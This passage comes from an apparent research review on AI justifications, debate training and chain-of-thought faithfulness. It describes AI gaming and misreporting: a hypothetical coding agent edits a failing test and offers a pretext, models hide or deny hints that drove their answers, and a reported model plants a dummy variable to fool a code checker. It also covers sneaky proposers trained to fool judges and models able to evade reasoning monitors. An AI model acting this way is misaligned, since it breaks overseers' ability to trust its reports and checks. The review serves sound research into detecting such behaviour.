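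The sneaky role gives the judge increasingly difficult practice. One early wrong solution that scored highly with the judge discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated that the seller's relatives had put pressure on him. A later one calculated how much paint two flatmates needed for 1,150 square feet of wall, at 400 square feet per gallon. It set out every step neatly, but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. After rounding up, this error raised the paint needed from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. A judge that learns from such examples has to check the division, because the style no longer reveals the error.

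Over successive rounds, the sneaky proposer needed more training to fool the judge. The helpful proposer solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately than in the earlier rounds. By the end, people could check its solutions about as well as those from before training, although the proposer was now much more accurate. The human results come from nearly 16,000 judgements by about 70 contractors.

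The helpful proposer remained less accurate than the one trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy for the sake of readability a "legibility tax". Part of the loss may arise because one text serves both as the model's working and as its explanation to others. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes separating the two by first training a solver for accuracy, then training a "translator" model to put the finished solution into a form that a weaker model can check.

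A translator might avoid most of the loss in accuracy for mathematics, where a valid proof is valid regardless of who found it or how. But its output would be worth very little as an account of why a model acted, because another model would be writing the reasons afterwards and would be rewarded for making them checkable. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanations of how a model reasoned, and they train only for legibility. In the coding agent's case, the translator could write a justification for the edited test that a developer could verify line by line without learning what led to the edit.

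### Why the result differs

The team also trained a proposer with no assigned role, rewarding it only with the judge's score, as in ordinary RLHF. With no check on correctness, they could train the proposer until fewer than 20% of its answers to these easy problems were right. They then added its solutions to the judge's training examples and started again. In later rounds, the proposer generally took longer to exploit the judge, and some judges became robust enough that it couldn't exploit them within the training period.

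So retraining the judge on the proposer's mistakes helps even when the proposer is rewarded only for persuasion. But people did not become significantly better at checking the solutions in this version. That comparison comes from a small pilot study with design flaws, such as always showing people the solutions in order of training round, so it can't show whether the assigned roles are necessary for readability.

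Both versions depend on known answers, because the judge has to learn which solutions were wrong. This is the main obstacle to using the method on justifications for actions. The researchers tested only one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. They hoped the habit of writing checkable solutions might carry over to tasks without an answer key, but they didn't test this.

The judge's size relative to the proposer also mattered. A judge with a ten-thousandth of the proposer's compute was too weak, and training against it produced gibberish. A judge as large as the proposer did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect the sneaky proposer could predict the mistakes of a judge so similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

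The helpful and sneaky proposers were the same model with different prompts, and the helpful one's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues think the shared parameters may be responsible. If so, training a model to mislead in one role can damage its work in another, at least temporarily. The DeepMind debate experiment did not test for this problem.

### Adding a critic

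None of these experiments included a critic that could reply to the model's claims. El and Zou's messages competed with each other, but a seller couldn't say that its rival had made up the claim about silicone. How much a critic would help depends on what misled the audience.

A critic should be most useful against invented facts that it can check. It could quote the product description, give the real death toll, or supply an input on which a program fails. Even simple software could have flagged the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment, as it did in several of the debates about hidden stories. Their evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to search it, so a critic that had already read it would save them most of the searching. Selective quotation and faulty causal reasoning would be harder to expose, because the judge has to follow an argument instead of checking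 a line.

The number of claims could be a problem in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. A critic limited to 100 words might refute two of seven false claims and leave the listener with the other five and 15 true ones. Trainers could also limit the number of claims, or make the proposer lose the whole debate if one claim is refuted. The second rule would make it risky to pad an argument with doubtful facts, but it would also punish an honest proposer for a minor slip. Nobody has tried it on this kind of conversation.

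Populist language is even harder for a critic to rebut. After training, El and Zou's models wrote more statements about the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A critic can't refute that with a line from the candidate's biography. It can object that the language is inflammatory, but the judges are the same voters who preferred that language. A critic trained on their votes might well learn to use it too. This matters for Hadfield's proposal because the contested judgements she has in mind often depend on what an audience finds appealing, with few facts for a critic to check.

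Danry and colleagues' result also raises a concern about the critic, because an objection is a kind of explanation. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, the reward still favoured accurate justifications when the critic attacked everything, provided that its false objections convinced the judge less often than its true ones. If people find deceptive objections more convincing than honest ones, as they did with explanations of headlines, the reward favours misleading justifications instead. The comparison is loose, because readers in that experiment never saw the two sides argue. If the proposer could reply to objections, the reward might favour accurate justifications again.

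Trainers could also pair a critic with a better-trained judge. Kirchner and colleagues improved the judge by training it on misleading solutions labelled with the right answers, and trainers could do the same with misleading justifications and objections from past debates. For disputes about conduct, someone would have to supply verdicts in place of right answers. The citizen juries in Hadfield's plan could do this if they had the time and evidence to investigate a case properly. The judge would then learn to predict what people conclude after investigating a justification, rather than what they approve in three minutes.

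## Experiments on justifying actions and following norms

A debate about an action usually has no known correct answer, so researchers have to decide what counts as a good justification. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) used hospital records to decide this. They trained a policy to choose treatments for sepsis, an infection so severe that organs start to fail, and based part of its reward on a debate about which evidence supported each treatment. This is the closest working precedent for Hadfield's proposal, because losing the debate makes the policy less likely to repeat the action. However, the arguments are facts selected from the patient's record, not free text.

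### A debate over medical treatment

The records cover 18,585 patients. For each four-hour period they contain 44 items about the patient, such as heart rate, platelet count and age. They also show which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs the doctors chose. Sukovic and Radanovic first trained a baseline policy on medical results alone. It earned 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller adjustments along the way for signs of organ failure. They then trained a second policy, and each treatment it chose led to a short game:

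1. A proposer argues for the new policy's treatment and a critic argues for the baseline's.
2. They take turns revealing items from the record, three each. They can't repeat or falsify an item.
3. The judge scores both treatments from those six items alone.
4. The debate reward is +5 if the new policy's treatment scores higher, −5 if it scores lower, and 0 if the two policies chose the same treatment.

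The policy's reward for each step combines the medical result with the result of the debate:

r = (1 − λ) × r_task + λ × r_debate

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If the patient dies at the last step but the policy wins the debate, the reward with λ = 0.5 is 0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 5 = −5. With λ = 0.75, it is 0, the same as if the patient had survived and the policy had lost the debate. With λ = 1, survival doesn't count. There is also a debate at every step, and patients' records have 13 steps on average. So even at λ = 0.5, a policy that won every debate would gain about 32 points from debating and only 7.5 from the patient's survival, before discounting of later rewards.

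As λ increased, the judge preferred the new policy's treatments to the baseline's more often, and ties fell from about 49% of decisions at λ = 0.25 to 35% at λ = 1. Sukovic and Radanovic report that medical performance declined in exchange, but describe the loss as small. Even the policy trained on debate alone remained competitive. None of these policies was used to treat patients, so they estimated performance from the old records, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

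The judge's training makes the small loss less surprising. The judge was a small neural network trained to prefer the treatment a doctor had given over one picked at random, so a treatment was justified if it resembled a doctor's choice. Nearly 94% of these patients had survived under their doctors' care, so a policy that learned to imitate doctors would do reasonably well even if the arguments were poor. The same λ could be much more harmful if the judge's standard had less to do with survival.

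### True facts that mislead the judge

Sukovic and Radanovic also measured how often the judge preferred the doctor's treatment when different methods selected the facts:

| Who chose the facts | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (six at random) | 65% |
| SHAP, a method that estimates which items most influenced the policy | about 70% |
| A trained proposer arguing for the doctor's treatment, unopposed | nearly 90% |
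| A proposer trained alone, then a critic | 38% |
| A proposer trained in debate, alternating with a critic | about 85% |

For the last two rows, the researchers froze each proposer and trained a new critic to beat it. The critic facing the proposer that had trained alone reduced the judge's accuracy well below the level for random facts, without making any false statements. Proposers that had trained against an opponent chose facts that were much harder to undermine. This is some of the best evidence that having an opponent during training improves the justification itself. The comparison isn't perfect, because the proposer trained alone had to reveal all its facts first. It did even worse when it alternated with the critic, but it had never trained in that format.

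The SHAP result bears on faithfulness because SHAP's estimate of what influenced the policy is the nearest thing in this experiment to a causal explanation. The trained debaters' facts convinced the judge more often than SHAP's did, which suggests that the most convincing facts often differed from the most influential ones. The proposer was also a separate network from the policy, so it had to learn which facts supported a treatment, but not why the policy had chosen it.

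### Learning a community's norms

The sepsis judge had a fixed standard, but a model that joins a community has to infer the standard from how its members behave. Wynn and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested this ability with a debate that a model could join only by following a hidden norm. The newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, answers difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two copies of GPT-5-nano that know the norm. If its message follows the norm, they share their answers and reasoning, which help it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

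The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary, like those in NormGym. Some require a symbol or a fixed phrase, such as "Great question!" at the start. Others set the number of words or paragraphs, or replace an ordinary word with an invented one, such as "plok" for "therefore". The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more often over 50 questions.

Memory alone was not enough. A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using a Claude Sonnet model didn't solve the problem. The researchers then added a module, a separate model call that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

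- Direct editing rewrites the message to resemble the other members' transcripts.
- Infer and edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- Theory of mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe about the norm and revises them after every debate.
- The contrastive module compares messages that gained a proper reply with messages that didn't.

The modules helped to varying degrees. Direct editing did best on average, following the norm about 61% of the time, although it never states a rule. Infer and edit succeeded 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B. Inserting a symbol or phrase was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard.

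The researchers next gave individual members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the theory-of-mind module correctly identified the norm of including a lightning-bolt symbol, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. Models that followed the norm better generally also copied more irrelevant habits.

Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

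Some of this copying follows from the instructions. The researchers told the direct-editing module to make messages consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which include personal habits. But they asked the contrastive module for the simplest rule that explained the refusals, and it still copied habits, though less often.

The norms in this experiment govern access to debate, not what counts as a good reason. The members never explain a refusal, the newcomer can't object to one, and the researchers didn't train any model to justify itself. The failure still matters for anyone who wants to teach meta-norms by example. Suppose the coding agent's team always quotes the specification when changing a test, and its senior developers also like to open with a joke. Copying both would do no harm, but if training examples or judges gave the joke as much weight as the quotation, the agent could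 learn to imitate the style of an acceptable justification without giving the evidence.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

A model that knows something about its judge can also change which position it defends. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which came before their 2026 experiment with human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues had models debate moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They first asked four models 300 questions in more than one wording to find each model's usual position, then kept the 145 questions on which no model's position changed with the wording.

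Before each consultancy and each turn-based debate, the researchers described the judge to the model as someone likely to disagree with its usual position, then asked which side it wanted to defend. In one example, the model usually put duty above retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that the described judge would like, but they rarely switched when given no description. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was told to be objective.

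Expecting an opponent didn't reliably discourage the models from switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Switching isn't necessarily dishonest, since the models had to persuade someone and a lawyer might make the same choice. But these models had not been trained to win debates. A policy rewarded for convincing a known audience would have an incentive to fit its actions, as well as its arguments, to that audience's prejudices.

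The models won more often when they defended their usual position. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge often held the same view as the models. It chose the same side in about 78% of repeated consultancies and 85% of repeated debates on the same question, whichever models were arguing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' usual positions, it rated the ones against those positions as clearer and more relevant. Training that rewards good arguments could therefore favour different justifications from training that rewards winning.

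### A program that checks the argument

Using a program instead of a judge removes the incentive to flatter. In one of the artificial worlds of *NormWorlds-CF*, Alice is an apprentice who wants to enter an archive during an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter, another permits entry during a rescue, and the second takes priority. A program works out that Alice may enter, which rule decides the case and which rule it overrides. It can also check how edits to the case affect the verdict. Alice may not enter if there is no emergency, the conflict is unresolved if neither rule has priority, and adding an irrelevant fact doesn't change the verdict.

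In the experiments, a small model was first trained to imitate worked examples. In the table, "proof" means naming the deciding rule, the defeated rule and the supporting facts. "Rejection" means refuting a wrong verdict or faulty justification by identifying the error and giving the evidence against it.

| What the examples contained | Correct verdicts | Correct proofs | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
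| Verdicts | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Verdicts and proofs | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Verdicts, proofs and rejections | 98% | 97% | 95% |

A model that had learned to justify right verdicts almost perfectly still couldn't fully refute a wrong one. This suggests that in debate training, a proposer and a critic need different practice, even if they share their parameters. The scores of zero exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a rejection counted only if every part was correct, and the models often got some parts right. Each row also comes from a single training run.

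The next experiments used reinforcement learning. Given a world and an edited version of it, the model had to say what kind of edit had occurred and what had changed as a result. Qwen3-4B trained with three different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Recognised how the verdict changed | Confused edits that matter with edits that don't |
|---|---|---|
| A completely correct record | 61% | 21% |
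| The change in the verdict only | 74% | 30% |
| Partial credit for the type of edit and each change | 75% | 22% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model too prone to report changes where there were none. Partial credit mostly prevented this. It also cut the share of sampled groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal, from 44% to 11%.

The skill didn't transfer well. When a smaller model was given new kinds of rule conflict, it identified the type of edit only 25.8% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing among the four types. The models were also analysing Alice's conduct rather than defending their own. Still, the experiments show that a reward can depend on the structure of an argument without relying on anyone's opinion.

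### Testing for consistency across cases

Most real communities don't have rules precise enough for a program, but trainers can still test whether a model applies its own reasons consistently. The coding agent claimed it had changed the test to match the specification. A tester could give it the same task twice, with a specification that requires 12.35 the first time and 12.34 the second. If the agent edited the test both times and gave the same reason, it would not be following the principle it cited. Trainers could also reword a case without changing its substance and see whether the model's position changes. This is a demanding test, since rewording changed the position of at least one of Carro and colleagues' four models on 155 of their 300 questions.

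In NormWorlds-CF, the program can determine which edits should affect the verdict. In other settings, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and people often disagree about this. A model accused of treating similar cases differently can usually find some distinction between them. It can also cite a principle so vague that it fits any action, such as having done what the situation required.

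An agent can also follow a bad principle consistently. One that always edited failing tests, and openly argued that tests should never delay a release, would count as consistent. Consistency can be misleading in a judge too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's steady verdicts may only mean that the arguments had little effect on them.

### Asking a separate jury

Trainers could also show a sample of justifications to a jury not used in training. If the training judge's approval kept rising while the jury's stayed flat, the policy would probably be exploiting the judge. Hadfield's citizen juries could review the important cases, and panels of models could review the rest.

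The choice of models and their speaking order can change the verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models assign blame in 1,000 disputes that had divided commenters on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". In its first verdicts, GPT-4.1 put no blame on the person telling the story in 79–85% of cases, compared with 51–52% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

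When both models in a pair answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini changed theirs in 28–41%. When the models spoke in turn, however, earlier verdicts strongly influenced GPT-4.1. A trainer could therefore get a different reward for the same conduct by changing the order in which the models speak.

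Discussion can also make a jury of models look more certain than it should. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model that read one another's answers with three copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The 2,400 questions included 800 on values and moral judgement. On the questions with reference answers, the copies that communicated were unanimously wrong more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. In longer exchanges, the three copies' answers were together worth little more than one independent opinion.

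The jurors' written reasons may not show how they reached their verdicts either. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading the others, the new answer could be predicted in 65.4% of cases before it had written any reasoning of its own. The figure was 22.3% when it changed its answer alone.

Trainers can reduce these problems by using different models as jurors and recording each vote before any discussion. They should also record how divided the jury was, because a four-to-three verdict on a contested act is weak grounds for a large reward. But the verdict measures only what a second audience finds acceptable, and that audience may have the same blind spots as the first.

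### Checking factual claims one by one

Many justifications contain checkable claims even when the conclusion is a matter of judgement. If the coding agent says that the specification changed in March, the test is older and no other program uses the old value, a checker can look up each claim in the repository. Models can do some of this checking on a large scale, as one did in the study of political persuasion.

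Scoring an agent by the percentage of its claims that are true would be easy to exploit. An agent could add nine trivial truths to one decisive falsehood and score 90%. Trainers could give more weight to the claims on which the conclusion depends, but identifying those claims again requires judgement. Some claims can't be looked up, such as that meeting a deadline justified the risk.

The larger weakness is that an accurate justification can leave out the one fact that would change the verdict. In the sepsis experiment, every item was true, and a critic could still get the judge to prefer the wrong treatment most of the time. Sukovic and Radanovic's robustness test offers a partial remedy. It resembles Buhl and her co-authors' suggestion to train a critic against a frozen proposer, except that the critic may add only true facts from the same record. For the coding agent, the critic could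 quote the specification, the instructions and the log of commands. If the judge kept accepting the justification after seeing the most damaging of these facts, the agent probably hadn't won by leaving something out. The test would still work only if the record contained the damaging facts and the judge recognised them as damaging.

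## Tests of whether the stated reason is the real one

Even if the coding agent's justification is true and a separate jury accepts it, the agent may have edited the test only because it was failing. To find out, researchers have to change something that might have influenced the agent and check whether its answer and its stated reasons change too.

Most of these experiments examine the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which users may never see. A justification is addressed to people and may differ greatly from this reasoning.

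### How the hint test works

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a planted hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. If the answer switches to C, count the hint as an influence.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

For example, the model might switch to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledge the hint in 12 of those 30. Its faithfulness rate would be 12/30, or 40%, because the 70 questions where it didn't switch are excluded.

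Some switches happen by chance, because models can change their answers when asked the same question again. If six answers in 100 change without a hint, and the changes are spread evenly over the three other options, two will land on the hinted one. The hint then accounts for only about 28 of the 30 switches. If neither of the two chance switches came with a mention of the hint, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 12/28, or 43%.

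### Results since 2023

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the cause. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes such reasoning as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems already fixed, much as Mercier and Sperber think people find reasons after they have acted.

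In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so length did not indicate honesty. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

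Some models deny seeing a hint they used, rather than just leaving it out of their explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote, "I don't see any hints in this question".

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint in the text changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and passed the unclear cases to three other models.

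| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

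The two methods disagree most on cases involving the professor's opinion. A word search counts any mention of the professor, but a model can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, as if the opinion had made no difference. Young's overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in Young's study and put DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate at 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young thinks this may be because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons within his study are safer, and its rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

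A model's acknowledgement rate also doesn't show how often it follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints that changed its answers, a far higher share than Seed-1.6-Flash, but it followed hints about twice as often. So for every 100 hinted questions, each model gave roughly 14 answers because of a hint it didn't acknowledge.

Most of these tests use hints that point to wrong answers, and models may acknowledge helpful hints less often. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

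### What an unmentioned hint proves

When a model's explanation leaves out the hint, it may be false, or it may be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish between the two. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the answers that changed to match the hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then applied two other tests to these cases.

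One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was helping to produce it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The other test makes the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the cases that the test could assess contained a step that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it, perhaps by making the model look harder for evidence on one side.

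This is a fair defence of the view that written reasoning helps produce the answer, but it's less reassuring about justifications. If a professor's remark led the model to search for arguments for answer C, those arguments may have produced the answer, but a reader wouldn't know from them that a different remark would have produced a different answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models repeated attempts. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that its explanations that omitted the hint were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a developer who asks it once would usually get an explanation that omits the hint. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in a pattern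 of black squares.

The hint test also doesn't count false mentions, where an explanation cites something that didn't affect the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts both false mentions and omissions. One of its examples adds the word "secretly" to the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report." The model's explanation is faithful if it mentions "secretly" when the word changed the answer and leaves it out when the word made no difference.

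Suppose an added word changes the answer to 20 of 100 such questions. The explanations mention the word in 10 of those 20 cases and in 40 of the other 80. The model would score 50% on the hint test, but its explanations mention the word at the same rate whether or not it changed the answer, so a reader can't use them to tell whether it did.

All of these tests need someone to choose in advance which factor to vary. A developer who asks why an agent changed a file may not know which of a hundred details in the agent's instructions to choose.

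### Reasoning that defends a trained habit

Even a faithful record of the model's reasoning can mislead if the reasoning started from its conclusion. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) calls this motivated reasoning and distinguishes it from unfaithfulness. A model might reach an answer by exaggerating every point in its favour, and then report that reasoning accurately.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the others, they rewarded it for picking one side of a choice, such as a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, they did not directly reward or penalise its reasoning. They then gave the trained model a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour.

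As training progressed, the model broke these principles more often and gave more reasons why its choice complied with them. One model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff on the grounds that it might not need the larger one in a year. Another reasoned that a racist essay would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

A strong judge detected motivated reasoning fairly well. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite what to look for, and it rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and the two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46.

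Howe and Carroll also tested whether a monitor would notice that an answer violated the constitution. They showed the monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, the answer alone and then the answer with its reasoning. As training went on, the monitor in more cases caught the violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

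The small monitor's mistakes resemble those of a judge that accepted more wrong puzzle solutions when it read only the proposer's defence. Gemini's performance may not carry over to debate training, because Gemini was more capable than the model it was judging, and debate is meant for judges weaker than the policy.

The experiment has other limits. Howe and Carroll ran each version once, on one model, with training that directly opposed the later instructions. In their main prompt, they also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which invites rationalisation. When they told the model just to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

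### What developers report about current models

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, now often discuss "monitorability", which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the reasoning only has to contain enough evidence to reveal the misbehaviour.

Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card's explanation that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

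OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. It considers Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but a model that misbehaves less often can still leave less evidence when it does.

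*Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, by akulakov, recounts an episode from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that resembles the coding agent's edit. The model wrote a script that used macros where it shouldn't have. At the top, it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The variable did nothing, but an automated checker might have taken it as a sign of compliance. The model's written reasoning didn't mention this. A tool Anthropic used to translate internal activity into words described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The tool's wording could be wrong, and this is only one case, but the useless variable is hard to explain any other way.

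### Why a debate verdict does not test faithfulness

Two agents might make the same edit and give the same true justification, even though one read the specification first and the other only guessed that the rule had changed. If the critic and the judge see only the code, the specification and the justification, both agents will earn the same reward on average, however skilled the critic is. Training therefore will not favour the agent whose stated reason is the real one.

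The critic could ask the agents what they read, but the agent that guessed could look up the specification before replying. A debate can reward faithfulness only if the critic has evidence that differs between an agent that read the specification and one that guessed.

One possible source is the model's private reasoning, which the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment couldn't see. Using the same 12 models, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the private reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. He looked at 10,506 answers that matched a misleading hint:

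| Where the hint came up | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A critic that saw only the visible answer would have found a mention in about a third of these cases, while one that could also read the reasoning would have found one in 88%. The true difference is probably smaller, because some of the search words, such as "consistent" and "pattern", can easily turn up by chance in a long chain of thought. The prompt also asked the models only to select an answer, not to justify it, so a short visible answer isn't necessarily an attempt to conceal anything. Young suspects the omissions are a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception.

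Howe and Carroll note that rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it, so the reasoning may be more useful for checking a trained model than for computing its reward.

### Giving the critic evidence about causes

An action log, which records the files an agent opened and the commands it ran, takes less work to use. If the log shows that the coding agent never opened the specification, reading it can't have been the reason for the edit. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of justifications, whether or not they are faithful. If a critic with logs exposed half of the unfaithful ones, and the judge agreed with it 90% of the time, the acceptance rate for unfaithful justifications would fall to 44% (0.80 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9)), giving faithful ones a clear advantage.

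The policy could remove this advantage by opening the specification every time, whether or not it went on to use it. That would still be some improvement, because the agent might find that the rule hadn't changed. But the log would no longer distinguish a real reason from a pretext, which is why logs are much better for disproving a stated reason than for confirming one.

Repeated runs under changed conditions are harder to fake. The critic could use the agent's stated reason to predict what it would do in a different situation, and a program could then run the agent in that situation. The earlier consistency test changed the specification while the test kept failing. The trainers could add a case in which the rule has changed but the test happens to pass, where an agent that acts on the specification should still update the test. Because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the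 trainers would need several runs of each version. The results might look like this:

| Situation | Edits in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| The rule has changed and the test fails | 19 |
| The rule has not changed and the test fails | 18 |
| The rule has changed and the test passes | 1 |

In these invented results, the edits depend on whether the test fails and hardly at all on the rule. The critic could show the judge the table without speculating about the agent's motives.

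Such results show what the policy usually does, but they can't rule out that the agent did consult the specification in the disputed case. Examining one justification also takes 60 runs, so trainers could test only a sample, and actions that can't be repeated can't be tested this way.

Measurements of a model's internal activity could in principle provide evidence about a particular run. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate this activity into words at each point in the model's reasoning. They train a classifier on the resulting traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful, and report that the method works across datasets and model architectures.

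However, a classifier has to learn from examples that someone has labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so any weakness in the labels carries over to it. Probes can also fail on a kind of model they weren't built for, as happened with the one Wen and colleagues tried. If trainers used such a classifier to compute the reward, the policy might learn to exploit the classifier's errors, as it does with a judge's. For now, internal measurements are better suited to raising suspicions that trainers can check with repeated runs.

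### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts used changed questions as a training signal. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning on a question and predicts its answer to a changed version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. For example, if the model answers C after reading that a professor favours C, the simulator predicts what the model would answer without that remark. Reasoning that hides the professor's influence will mislead the simulator, however convincing it is.

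When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the influence. The researchers keep the new version only if it leads the simulator to the right prediction. They then train the model to prefer faithful reasoning over unfaithful reasoning. This was five times more efficient than reinforcement learning alone.

The score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator recognises that a hint changed the answer, and how often it correctly concludes that a hint didn't. If the rates are 40% and 90%, the score is √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60%. A model that attributed every answer to a hint would score 0, because the simulator would never correctly conclude that a hint hadn't changed the answer.

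Training raised this score by about 35 points. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The improvement also did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. The models had apparently learned to report certain kinds of influence, but were still far from being able to say in general why they had acted.

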